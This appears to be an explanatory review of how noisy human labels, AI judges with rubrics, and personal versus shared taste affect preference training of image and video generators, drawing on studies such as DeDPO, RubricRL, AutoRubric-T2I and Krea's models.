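DeDPO matched the results of fully human labels with a quarter of the human labeling. For SD1.5, adding the AI's labels without the correction gave slightly worse results than leaving them out. When an AI judge compared SDXL images for 200 prompts, it chose DeDPO's as better overall than those from the uncorrected mixture of human and AI labels in more than three-quarters of cases. On pairs from HPDv2, however, all the methods except simple imitation scored within 0.1 of one another, and DeDPO did slightly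 worse than the uncorrected mixture on SD1.5.

CLIP agreed with people on only about half the pairs, so its labels were nearly worthless. According to the theory, DeDPO should then have done about as well as training on the 1,250 human labels alone. It did on SDXL, but on SD1.5 it scored 21.90, well above the 21.76 from human labels alone. Some of that gain must have come from something other than information in CLIP's labels, perhaps the stronger push from the corrected pairs.

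The type of error matters when choosing a remedy. Soft labels scored below ordinary DPO when the errors came from the AI (21.64 against 21.71), but above it when the errors were random flips (21.62 against 21.49). DeDPO did best in both cases, with 21.91 and 21.72, but unlike soft labels, it uses knowledge of which labels came from people.

### Real disagreement and larger datasets

Flipping labels artificially allows a clean experiment, but developers want to know whether labels that real raters agreed on train a better model. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this with AI-generated video in *Aligning Human Sense*. Four people scored each video, and the high-agreement set contained only videos on which all four gave the same score or one person differed by a single point. This rule excluded 29% of the videos when raters scored how well the video matched the requested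 action, and 43% when they scored the quality of its motion.

The researchers trained the same kind of reward model on different sets of scores, then tested how often each one picked the better of two new videos. The figures exclude ties.

| Training scores | Action | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, smaller set | 74.2% | 80.3% |
| High agreement, same size | 78.8% | 84.8% |
| Unfiltered, full set | 80.3% | 86.4% |
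| Full set, with disputed scores replaced | 83.3% | 87.9% |

With equal amounts of data, training on scores that raters agreed on gave better results. Training on the full unfiltered set did better still, which suggests that more data can make up for noise. But the percentages fit a test of only 66 untied pairs, which would make the high-agreement set's advantage at equal size three pairs and the full set's lead over it one pair. When ties were included, the high-agreement set stayed ahead of the full set. Filtering may also have changed which videos the model learned from, since people tend to agree more on easy ones.

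In the last row, a model trained on the high-agreement videos rescored the disputed ones. Zhai and colleagues used the resulting reward model to train Wan2.1, an open video generator. With each of two reinforcement learning methods, the generator's average score on automatic tests was about one point higher than with a reward model trained on all the unfiltered scores. This is one of the few results that measure how real rater disagreement affects a generator, though the study replaced disputed scores rather than getting raters to agree.

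*DenseDPO* (2025), another study of video, compared the effects of label quality and quantity. Flipping 20% or 40% of the labels made every measure clearly worse, and doubling the number of labels gave the best results. Training on half the labels was better than training on all of them with 40% flipped, which the paper takes as a sign that quality matters more than quantity. But the $(1-2e)^2$ rule already predicts a large gap, because a dataset with 40% of its labels flipped keeps only 4% of its original signal, while half the labels keep 50%. By the same rule, the two datasets would be equally useful at a flip rate of about 15%.

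Pham and colleagues found that adding data stopped helping when the extra labels came from an AI that made systematic errors. They kept about 1,200 human labels and added increasing numbers of AI-labelled pairs. Ordinary DPO's PickScore peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 extra pairs, then fell slightly to 21.69 with 98,000. DeDPO stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 throughout. As the dataset grew, human labels made up a smaller share of it, so ordinary DPO increasingly learned the AI's preferences instead of the raters'.

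## Rubrics applied by AI judges

An AI judge is a model that reads images and text and applies a rubric in place of a human rater. Developers use AI judges in reinforcement learning mainly because people can't score pictures fast enough. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, trained generators on 11,000 prompts, going through the set three times and making 16 pictures per prompt. With a ten-question checklist, those 528,000 pictures would require about 5.3 million answers. At five seconds per answer, a person would need more than 7,000 hours. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, paid their raters $85 an hour. At that rate, human ratings for one training run would cost over $600,000. Training would also stop after every batch until the answers arrived.

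A reward model trained on votes is also fast, but it returns one number for overall appeal. A rubric for human raters has to suit every prompt, so its questions are general, such as whether the requested objects are present. An AI model can write a new rubric for each of 11,000 prompts, with questions as specific as whether the image shows exactly three red mugs.

### Ten questions for each prompt

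RubricRL uses one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, both to write the rubric and to apply it:

1. The researchers give o4-mini the prompt and a list of aspects to consider, such as lettering, object counts, positions and aesthetics. They ask for ten criteria.
2. They repeat the request several times with the aspects in a new random order, so that the aspects listed first don't dominate. They pool the results and drop any vague or malformed criteria.
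3. o4-mini picks the ten criteria that matter most for this prompt.
4. For each generated picture, o4-mini answers 1 if the picture fully meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The average of the ten answers is the reward.

Feng and colleagues' formula gives all ten criteria equal weight, although they describe the weighting as adapting to the prompt. If one criterion requires three red mugs, a picture with two mugs loses a tenth of the reward, as much as it would lose for dull light. The prompt affects the weighting only through the choice of criteria. If four of the ten concern the mugs, the mugs count for 40% of the reward.

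Ten people checked 1,000 of these criteria, written for 100 prompts. They judged that 98.1% fitted the prompt and just under 1% required something the prompt hadn't mentioned. o4-mini's answers matched human answers 94.8% of the time. This figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, which would be high if most answers were yes.

Small error rates also add up over a checklist. If a judge answers ten questions about each picture, and each answer has an independent 5.2% chance of being wrong, about 41% of pictures will get at least one wrong answer.

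### How one wrong answer changes the update

For two of its generators, RubricRL turns rewards into training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each picture with others made from the same prompt. A picture's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the group's standard deviation, calculated by dividing by the number of pictures minus one. Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one update can go.

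Suppose four pictures score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The average is 0.7 and $s$ is 0.141, so the first picture's advantage is 0.2 / 0.141, or 1.41. Now suppose o4-mini wrongly marks the second picture as meeting one more criterion.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reward | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Advantage | 1.41 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Reward with one wrong answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
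| Advantage | 1.17 | 0.50 | −0.83 | −0.83 |

Training now makes the generator more likely to produce the second picture, which should have had no effect. The mistake also weakens the push towards the best picture and strengthens the push away from the other two.

The effect is larger when the pictures are equally good. If all four should score 0.7 and the judge answers correctly, no picture has an advantage and the group adds nothing to the generator's training. If the judge gets one answer wrong in the second picture's favour, that picture gets an advantage of 1.5, the highest possible in a group of four, and the others get −0.5. The judge's mistakes can therefore account for more of the training signal as the generator improves and its pictures become more alike. Systematic mistakes do more harm than random ones, as with human labels.

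Feng and colleagues made 16 pictures per prompt but trained on only four, some with the highest rewards and the rest drawn at random. This scored 0.847 on GenEval, a test described below, compared with 0.835 for making only four. However, a picture is more likely to be selected if the judge's wrong answer raises its reward, so this method probably also passes on more of the judge's mistakes.

### What RubricRL improved

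GenEval uses an object detector to check whether pictures contain the right objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions. Scores run from 0 to 1. Feng and colleagues tested two image generators, one built on the language model Phi3 (3.8 billion parameters) and the other on Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion). They trained each generator with several rewards under the same settings.

| Reward used in training | Phi3 | Qwen2.5 |
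|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.762 | 0.524 |
| HPSv2 | 0.804 | 0.556 |
| Best other rival | 0.809 | 0.573 |
| RubricRL | 0.847 | 0.601 |

GenEval favours RubricRL because the benchmark tests much the same things as the checklist, while HPSv2 was trained to predict overall preference. The researchers therefore also showed people images that models trained with the different rewards had generated from 100 prompts. People chose RubricRL's images most often.

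Phi3's counting score rose from 0.456 to 0.613, but Qwen2.5's slipped from 0.250 to 0.247. Feng and colleagues attribute this to errors by o4-mini, which miscounted objects in muddled pictures, such as those with overlapping zebras. Those errors can't be the whole explanation, because the counting score rose to 0.375 when they used the same judge only to select the best four of eight pictures from the original Qwen2.5. So o4-mini could often tell a better count from a worse one, but training on its answers didn't improve Qwen2.5's counting.

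The method also worked on two diffusion models, with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Qwen-Image's score rose from 0.841 to 0.909 and FLUX.1-dev's from 0.812 to 0.897. Training on HPSv2 lowered both models' scores.

### Learning the criteria from human choices

RubricRL doesn't tie its ten criteria to human preferences, because o4-mini selects them. Two systems from May 2026 instead use human preference pairs to derive criteria that explain those preferences.

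In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) learned a single weighted rubric from 256 image pairs, about 0.02% of HPDv3. They chose pairs with varied prompts and a clear winner according to an existing reward model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then looked at each pair, explained why the winner had won, and turned the explanation into general rules. A judge model scored every image on every rule by the probability it gave to the answer "yes".

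The next step decides which rules to keep. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the preferred image's score on rule $j$ in pair $i$, minus the rejected image's score. The method chooses weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \ln \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j \Delta_{ij}\Big) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, which falls as the weighted rubric predicts more of the human choices. The second part is a penalty that grows with the weight given to each rule. A rule that predicts little, or repeats another rule, ends up with a weight of zero because including it would raise the second penalty by more than it lowers the first. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strict this pruning is.

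The system then looks for pairs that the surviving rules get wrong. Gemini identifies what the rubric is missing and writes new rules, and the fitting starts again. Early rounds focus on pairs where the rubric confidently picked the wrong image, and later rounds on pairs where both images scored well. The system drops a pair after selecting it four times, because its label may be noise.

VisionReward also predicts preferences with a weighted sum of yes/no answers, but people wrote its 61 questions, whereas in AutoRubric-T2I they supply only the preference choices. AutoRubric-T2I's rubric still depends on more human data than the 256 pairs, because the reward model that helped select those pairs was presumably trained on many more votes.

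*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses as few as 100 preference pairs and no fitted weights. For each pair, a model writes five candidate rubrics that explain the preference. A separate call applies each candidate to the same pair and checks that it picks the preferred image. If it doesn't, the model revises the rubric up to five times. Finally, a model merges the rubrics that passed into one structured rubric. The version written by Gemini 3.1 Pro has themes such as lighting, anatomy and lettering, each with specific points to check.

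This check is weak. If the winning picture happens to have warmer light, a rubric that rewards warm light will pass, even if the person chose the picture for its hands. About 87% of candidate rubrics passed on the first attempt, and the system discarded fewer than 4%. AutoRubric-T2I is stricter because a rule has to help across all the training pairs. The pairs used in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* came from a collection of pictures made by GPT-4o, and the paper doesn't say who labelled them.

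Both papers measured how often their judges chose the same image as people did on the 1,000 pairs in the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2.

| Judge | Rubric from | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | AutoRubric-T2I | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | AutoRubric-T2I | 64.1% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | AutoRubric-T2I | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Auto-Rubric as Reward | 57.6% | 62.7% |
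| GPT-5 | Auto-Rubric as Reward | 70.5% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Auto-Rubric as Reward | 75.1% | 78.9% |

A better judge helps more than a better rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro without a rubric beats every AutoRubric-T2I result in the table. When Qwen3-VL-8B rated each image separately without a rubric, it scored 58.0% with half credit for ties, so the rubric added about 4.5 points. Kao and colleagues report that score as 26.5% because they count ties as wrong answers, which makes the improvement look much larger.

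Using Kao and colleagues' rubric, Gemini 3 Flash reached 70.0% accuracy in predicting human choices on the HPDv3 test set, and Qwen3-VL-8B reached 63.9%. The reward model HPSv3 scored higher in the same evaluation, at 74.0%. It was trained on over a million pairs, with choices of the same kind as those in the test set.

### Which parts of the systems matter

Kao and colleagues added the parts of AutoRubric-T2I one at a time. They started from AutoRule, an earlier method that extracts rules from a model's explanations, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. These are the results on Multimodal RewardBench 2 for rubrics learned from two sources of pairs:

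| Added part | HPDv3 pairs | Pick-a-Pic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRule alone | 59.1% | 56.4% |
| Pruning, negative weights allowed | 59.2% | 56.8% |
| Positive weights only | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| Further rounds with random pairs | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Further rounds with misjudged pairs | 61.3% | 61.0% |
| Varied starting pairs | 62.5% | 62.4% |

With 1,000 test pairs, a one-point gain from a single step could easily be due to chance. The total gains of 3.4 and 6.0 points are more convincing, and every step brings a gain for both sources. Banning negative weights also makes the rubric easier to understand, because a negative weight means that a picture loses reward for meeting a criterion.

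*Auto-Rubric as Reward* varied the number of candidate rubrics per pair. With Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on HPDv3 rose from 69.8% with one candidate to 70.2% with five and 74.4% with 20. Rubrics written by one model can also help another. In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.5% when it used rubrics written by the much weaker Qwen3-VL-8B, and to 79.2% when it used its own.

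For training generators, the judge again contributed more than the rubric. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* had FLUX.1-dev make two pictures per prompt and gave 1 to the judge's choice and −0.1 to the other. With Gemini 3.1 Pro judging without a rubric, the GenEval score rose from 0.66 to 0.77, and with the rubric it reached 0.80. On BAGEL, a stronger generator, the rubric accounted for half of the improvement from 0.82 to 0.92. (FLUX.1-dev started at 0.81 in RubricRL's test, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable.)

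Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and tested how well it followed short instructions. Training with their rubric raised the score from 65.3 to 71.6, while training with HPSv3 raised it to 68.8. They also asked 30 people to choose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. The participants chose the rubric-trained model's picture 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The reported margin of error, about four points either way, is what 600 independent choices would give. But the choices cover only 20 prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

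### Hard requirements and graded quality

When a rubric averages its scores, a high score on one criterion can offset a failure on another. OpenAI's developer guide *Image Evals for Image Generation and Editing Use Cases* (January 2026) prevents this for some criteria by treating them as gates, which an image passes or fails, and grades other qualities from 0 to 5.

One of the guide's examples is a flyer for a coffee shop. Following the instructions and getting the text exactly right are pass/fail criteria. Layout, fit with the requested style, and visual quality are scored against written descriptions. For visual quality, 5 means clean, 3 means usable with minor faults, and 0 to 2 means unusable because of obvious faults. The flyer passes only if it meets both pass/fail criteria and scores at least 3 on each of the others. The guide tells developers not to average the scores, so good typography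 can't make up for a misspelled offer.

Under the same kind of rule, both pictures of the red mugs would fail, the lovely one because a mug is missing and the accurate one because it got only 2 for aesthetics. That works for deciding whether to show either picture to a customer. It is less useful for reinforcement learning, because both failures get the same reward and the generator can't learn which one was closer to passing. A developer could use the gates to decide what to release and train on the separate scores.

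The guide also suggests a text check that doesn't rely on a judge's opinion. A model transcribes all the lettering in the picture, and a program compares it with a list of required phrases. The example shows how easily a reference answer can be wrong, because a flyer that followed the prompt perfectly would fail. The prompt asks for "20% OFF - Mon-Thu" with hyphens, but the list has a bullet and a longer dash. The list also omits the shop's name, so the program would count it as extra text.

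The guide still uses human raters for usability. On its form for mock-ups of app screens, raters say whether they would use the image to develop a real product, explain what is wrong if not, and score its clarity from 1 to 5.

### How often AI judges agree with people

On the text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 74.4% of the time, and the HPSv3 reward model did so 60.2% of the time. People agreed with one another 95.3% of the time. The best result in the table above, 78.9%, comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026. Models released since then may do better.

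The way Hu and colleagues built the benchmark exaggerates the gap between AI judges and people. They had nine AI models judge every pair twice and removed pairs on which at least 90% of the answers matched, which took out the comparisons that AI judges find easy. Three people then rated each remaining pair, and the researchers removed pairs on which people disagreed strongly or had no clear preference, leaving about half. According to the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), reviewers also checked disagreements between raters and corrected judgements where they thought it necessary. Independent raters would therefore not reach 95.3% on ordinary pairs; ImageReward's trained raters reached 65.3%.

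Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 both agreed with people less often when the two images came from the same generator, a difference the average does not show. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement fell from 79.7% for pairs from different generators to 70.4% for pairs from the same one, and GPT-5's fell from 75.6% to 66.8%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for reinforcement learning, because the judge always compares images from one generator during training.

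Agreement depends on the task too. The benchmark's raters scored following the prompt, picture quality and lettering separately, but its accuracy figures use only their overall preference. The closest substitute for figures by criterion is the breakdown by type of image edit:

| Type of edit | Pairs | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or changing a lot of text | 114 | 84.6% | 83.3% |
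| General edits (Emu-Edit) | 329 | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Combining several images | 178 | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Lettering is probably easier to judge because a judge can compare it with the instruction word by word. When an edit combines several images, the judge has to check what came from each one and whether the result looks natural. This difference may help explain why o4-mini agreed with people on 94.8% of RubricRL's narrow questions, while stronger models agree with them on only about three-quarters of overall choices.

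Hu and colleagues had seven judges pick the best of eight images, and the judges that agreed more with people on the benchmark tended to pick better images. When GPT-5 picked the images, an older FLUX model's score on a test of prompt-following rose from 73% to 79%.

### What calibration means for a machine

A developer can calibrate an AI judge by rewriting the criteria, adding anchors and examples, or adjusting the weights, then testing the judge on gold items, as with human raters. A fixed version of a model doesn't get tired or drift over six months, but it can be consistently wrong, and repeating the ratings doesn't help much.

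Hu and colleagues tested this by taking a majority vote over nine answers from the same judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy across all four of the benchmark's tasks rose from 71.3% to 72.5%. If its mistakes had been independent, nine votes would have raised it to about 92%, so the model must repeat nearly all of its mistakes from run to run. GPT-5 also gained only about a point, and the Qwen3-VL models gained nothing. Agreement between repeated runs shows that a judge is reliable, but it doesn't show that the judge's answers are valid.

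Swapping the order of the images reveals more about a judge than repeating the question. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 91.7% of HPDv3's pairs in their original order and 61.5% after a swap. So for at least 30% of the pairs, its choice depended on which image came first. Telling the judge to ignore the order didn't remove this dependence, and the learned rubric narrowed the gap only from 30.2 points to 27.8.

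Adding examples of human preferences, with reasons, narrowed the gap to 8.9 points and raised average accuracy from 78.3% with the rubric alone to 90.8%. A gain this large from a fixed set of examples needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. A developer can limit the remaining bias by showing the judge every pair in both orders and discarding verdicts that change.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the benchmark's reasoning task, judges compare two answers to a visual problem, and some answers include sketches. GPT-5 chose correctly 38.9% of the time when the better answer was text alone and the worse one had images, and 88.2% of the time when the reverse was true. Of the 15 judges tested, 14 favoured images in this way, including models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. When the better answer was text alone, a majority vote among most of them would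 choose the wrong one, and their agreement would make that choice look reliable. Only a comparison with human ratings can show whether image judges share a similar bias towards, say, dramatic lighting.

Hu and colleagues conclude that human evaluation remains essential. Since AI judges can rate images in large numbers, human labels are most valuable as gold items that test the judge on one criterion at a time. These items should come from the generator being trained, because a judge that did well on an older model's obviously flawed images may do worse when a better model produces pairs that are close in quality.

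The set doesn't have to be huge. If a judge is right about 75% of the time, 100 random items measure its accuracy to within about 8.5 percentage points and 400 to within about 4. But if 5% of pictures have a deformed hand, 400 random pictures contain only about 20, too few to tell a judge that catches 60% of them from one that catches 80%. The developer should deliberately add more pictures with rare faults and count missed faults separately from false alarms, because when the judge misses deformed hands, training doesn't discourage the generator from producing them. The developer also needs new gold items after changing the judge, rewriting the rubric or training the generator long enough to change how its pictures look.

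## What is lost when raters are made to agree

Screening raters, discarding disputed pairs and checking work against gold items all push labels towards a single verdict. That does little harm when the question is how many mugs a picture shows, because there is only one right answer. But one careful person can love a picture of a foggy forest that another finds dreary. If a developer trains or selects raters until they agree about the forest, or discards the pairs they dispute, the labels become more consistent but describe fewer people's tastes. How much is lost depends partly on how far tastes differ, which psychologists have measured.

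### Shared and private taste

When two people disagree about a picture, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have answered carelessly. Asking both to rate it again helps to tell which, because raters usually repeat a real preference but often don't repeat a careless answer.

For *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks for liking and 100 men's faces for attractiveness, both from 1 to 7. The women repeated the ratings a week later. About half followed their own taste, and the rest judged by what they thought other people would like.

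The researchers split the variation in scores by source, using a method that the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp had applied to faces. Some pictures please nearly everyone, which is shared taste. Private taste is a person's stable tendency to like a particular picture more or less than its popularity and her own severity would predict. If $V$ is the variance from each source, then

$$\text{private share of taste} = \frac{V_{\text{private}}}{V_{\text{private}} + V_{\text{shared}}}$$

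These are the results for the women who followed their own taste:

| Source of variation | Abstract artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Overall severity of each person | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error and differences between sessions | 24.4% | 19.7% |
| **Private share of taste** | **74%** | **36%** |

If severity also counts as taste, the private shares rise to 79% and 44%. The single-rater ICC for the artworks would be only about 0.16, because it treats everything except shared taste as error. A developer who saw that figure might blame the raters, although most of their disagreement was stable from one week to the next.

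*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* made a similar comparison for other questions. The table combines its results with Leder and colleagues' figures, which here include both groups of women.

| Judgement | Correlation between two people | Correlation of one person's first and second ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Attractiveness of a face | 0.48 to 0.58 | 0.80 |
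| Dominance of a face | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Liking for an abstract artwork | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.71 |

When people judge the gender of a face, they agree with each other almost as well as they agree with themselves, so making them agree loses little individual opinion. The gap between these two kinds of agreement varies between questions about faces, which is another reason to measure agreement separately for each criterion. The gap is much wider for abstract art. Landscapes seem to be closer to faces, since according to *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, people tend to agree about both, but much less about abstract images.

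A dataset's average scores can be very reliable and still be a poor guide to what any one person likes. The average artwork scores from each group had a reliability of 0.92, even though the correlation between two women's scores was only about 0.2. This matches the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives a reliability of 0.92 for the average of 47 raters with an individual reliability of 0.2. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, which used a standard set of images, the average beauty ratings from two random halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.976, while the correlation between two individual raters averaged 0.40.

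Telling the women to ignore their own taste did little to increase their agreement about the artworks. Private variance fell from 1.34 to 0.97, but shared variance stayed at about 0.46 and error rose. The women seem to have held back their own preferences without finding a common standard to replace them. For faces, however, shared variance rose from 1.18 to 1.43.

They were also poor at guessing other people's taste in art. Their average guesses correlated at 0.64 with what the other group liked, compared with 0.98 for faces. A developer who asks raters to predict what customers will like may therefore get good predictions for portraits but poor ones for abstract posters. Detailed guidelines would probably raise agreement about the posters, as they did for hate speech, but the raters would be agreeing on how to apply the guidelines, not on what customers like.

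The participants were women aged 19 to 33, mostly psychology students in Vienna, so the exact percentages may not apply to other people. Leder and colleagues also chose images that varied widely in appeal, which increases the shared part. Pictures from one good generator vary less in appeal, so private taste could account for more of the disagreement about them.

### Predicting what one person likes

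If private taste is stable, a model should be able to learn some of it. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, built a dataset called PAMELA to test this. It has about 70,000 ratings from around 200 people, covering 5,077 images (1,977 in artistic styles and 3,100 photographic) from two recent generators, FLUX.2 and Google's Nano Banana. Fifteen people rated the aesthetic quality of each image on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", which is descriptive annotation in Röttger and colleagues' terms.

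The team trained a model to predict a particular person's rating from the picture, its prompt, some information about the person, such as age and gender, and a set of numbers that the model learns for each user. A new user has no such numbers, so the model estimates them from 15 pictures that the person has rated. It first calculates a profile:

$$\text{profile} = \frac{\sum_i r_i v_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

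Here $v_i$ is a list of numbers describing picture $i$, and $r_i$ is the person's rating. The model then finds the five known users with the most similar profiles and combines their learned numbers, giving closer matches more weight. Because the profile is a weighted average, even a picture the person disliked moves the profile slightly toward it, so people's profiles may differ less than their tastes do.

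Maerten and colleagues then tested how often the model picked the image that people had rated higher:

| Test | HPSv3 | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|
| Average preferences | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| Individual preferences | 64.3% | 66.3% |
| Pairs on which users conflict, known users | – | 61.4% |
| Pairs on which users conflict, new users | – | 55.2% |

The personalized model's two-point lead on individual preferences is small, and personalization may not explain all of it. The personalized model was trained on other ratings from PAMELA and ratings of artworks and photographs, while HPSv3 was trained on choices between pictures made for the same prompt. Comparing the same network with and without information about the user would better isolate the effect of personalization.

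The conflicting pairs are a better test of personalization. When two people prefer different pictures in a pair, a single score for everyone can be right about only one of them, so it gets 50%. The personalized model beats that by 11.4 points for users whose earlier ratings were in its training data, but by only 5.2 points for new users.

Some of the remaining errors involve pairs for which people had hardly any preference. Someone using a slider may score two equally pleasing pictures 70 and 71, which the test counts as a choice. When the team left out pairs with similar scores, the personalized model's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. HPSv3's accuracy also rose, and the difference between the two models grew only slightly. Much of what looks like unpredictable taste is therefore probably noise in the scores.

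The researchers also used the reward model to improve pictures. For each of 18 prompts, a language model wrote 20 variations, FLUX.2-dev turned them into pictures, and the reward model picked the best. The language model then wrote more variations based on the winner, for up to five rounds. Six people from the original dataset compared the results without knowing which method had produced each one. The last column shows the researchers' Elo scores converted into win rates.

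| How the picture was chosen | Elo score | Chance of beating the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized model, for this viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| Personalized model, for another viewer | 1038 | 53% |
| Original, with no optimization | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align, another general quality scorer | 922 | 37% |

Viewers liked pictures made for them best, but they also preferred pictures made for someone else to the originals. Of the 49-point gain, 22 points came from changes that suited other people too, which fits the idea that taste is partly shared. The study had only six viewers, too few to estimate how large the personal part would be for most people.

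### Krea's case against pooled taste

Krea, a start-up that makes AI design tools, objects to pooling people's tastes for a different reason. In 2025 it worked with Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, on an image generator called FLUX.1 Krea. Krea argued that fine-tuning a model on everyone's preferences at once makes it worse than it could be. LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details* summarizes Krea's reasoning that large and varied data help when there is a right answer, as with lettering, anatomy or following the prompt, but that mixing different aesthetic tastes is "almost adversarial". Krea's example is one person who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. A model trained on both people's choices may not lean far enough towards either style to please anyone.

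Whether mixing tastes gives a bland result depends on how quickly people's liking falls off. Put styles on a line from 0 (minimalist) to 1 (lavish), and suppose each person's liking drops with the square of the distance from their favourite. If one favourite is 0 and the other is 1, the average liking for a picture at $x$ is

$$-\frac{x^2 + (1-x)^2}{2} = -\left(x-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}$$

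Average liking is highest at 0.5, a compromise that is nobody's favourite. If people instead like only pictures within 0.2 of their favourite, nobody likes the compromise, and average liking is highest near the two ends.

In that second case, one style can crowd out the other. Suppose 60% of people like the lavish style, 40% like the minimalist one, and the reward $r$ for a picture is the share of people who like it. Before training, the generator makes each style half the time. The standard training objective multiplies each picture's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the odds of a lavish picture over a minimalist one become $e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1}$, or 7.4 to 1. The lavish style then makes up 88% of the output, or 98% with $\beta$ at 0.05. This happens even though the labels contain no mistakes and the developer hasn't discarded any.

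Lee and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety in Krea 2, the company's later generator. They were training a prompt expander, a language model that turns a user's short request into a detailed description for the generator. They report that it can settle on a single safe "house style" that earns high rewards, so they added a reward for differences between the pictures made from one request. When they reduced the weight of this reward too far during training, the variety quickly disappeared. A program measures those differences, so the reward might also encourage changes that a user wouldn't care about.

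### How Krea trained its models

Public preference datasets have often introduced a bias towards symmetry, soft textures and bland compositions, according to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*. To make FLUX.1 Krea, Krea started with a version of FLUX that had not gone through the usual aesthetic training. It fine-tuned this model on pictures its team had picked by hand and on good outputs from an earlier Krea model. It then ran several rounds of preference optimization on its own labels, using raters who knew the model's weaknesses. The company reported that post-training needed fewer than a million examples.

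For Krea 2, Lee and colleagues started preference training with a large set of machine-made preference pairs and finished with human labels alone, all from people inside the company who knew the model's quirks. They found that ordinary DPO often widened the gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected images by making both less likely, at different rates. The generator then drifted from what it had learned in pretraining and began producing visible artifacts, so the team changed the loss to limit the drift.

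Krea 2's reinforcement learning stage follows the division in Krea's argument. It uses a reward model trained on the in-house preferences to score aesthetics. A separate rubric for each prompt lists requirements that an AI judge can check, and other rewards cover lettering and structural faults.

None of this shows that the in-house labels caused the improvement. FLUX.1 Krea differed from other models in its starting point, its fine-tuning pictures and its preference data. To isolate the effect of the labels, Krea would have to train two copies of the same model, one on its own preference labels and the other on an equal number of pooled labels, and then test both with people who have different tastes.

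Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports, without giving figures, that the model beat earlier open models and matched the company's own FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests. If that is right, a model trained to a small team's taste did well with a broader group. This supports Krea's method, but it also suggests that much of the team's taste is shared.

Lee and colleagues reported in June 2026 that Krea 2 was among the top ten models on Artificial Analysis. But its larger version came eighth out of nine in a ranking based on 4,366 blind votes by professional graphic designers, according to Inc. Russia, which did not name the organizer. Neither ranking tests Krea's claim directly, because both pool the votes of people with different tastes.

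Krea also has a commercial reason to argue that most image models look alike. Fast Company's *Welcome to the age of the underdog AI model* reported that Krea had raised $83 million at a $500 million valuation. Its co-founder Victor Perez said it was aiming at a smaller, more niche market. He also described the underlying problem, which is that researchers are good at optimizing a metric, but nobody has a satisfactory one for something so subjective.

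The two versions of Krea 2 are weak evidence of what heavier post-training does. fal (2026), which sells access to both, describes the medium version as extensively post-trained, with stable and consistent outputs. The large version had lighter post-training and is rawer and more flexible. But it is also more than twice the size, so the difference could come from size or post-training.

### A small team can also agree

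Krea's argument doesn't really count against agreement between raters, because a small team that shares an art direction will probably agree about pictures more often than strangers do, and so produce more consistent labels. In the terms used earlier, Krea replaced descriptive labels from a crowd with prescriptive labels from a few people. Coyne's extension account fits this well, since the raters' job is to apply the company's taste.

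The dispute is therefore about whose standard the raters should apply, and to which criteria. Krea and the builders of pooled datasets largely agree about anatomy and lettering, but pooling ratings of aesthetics produces a standard that nobody chose. That standard still depends on who took part, and HPDv3's raters were mostly young. When Maerten and colleagues used their model to optimize pictures for different age groups, the pictures for younger users were consistently more saturated. They conclude that existing reward models reflect the tastes of dominant groups of raters. This is plausible, but it is based on a model's predictions about age groups rather than a direct comparison of what people of different ages chose.

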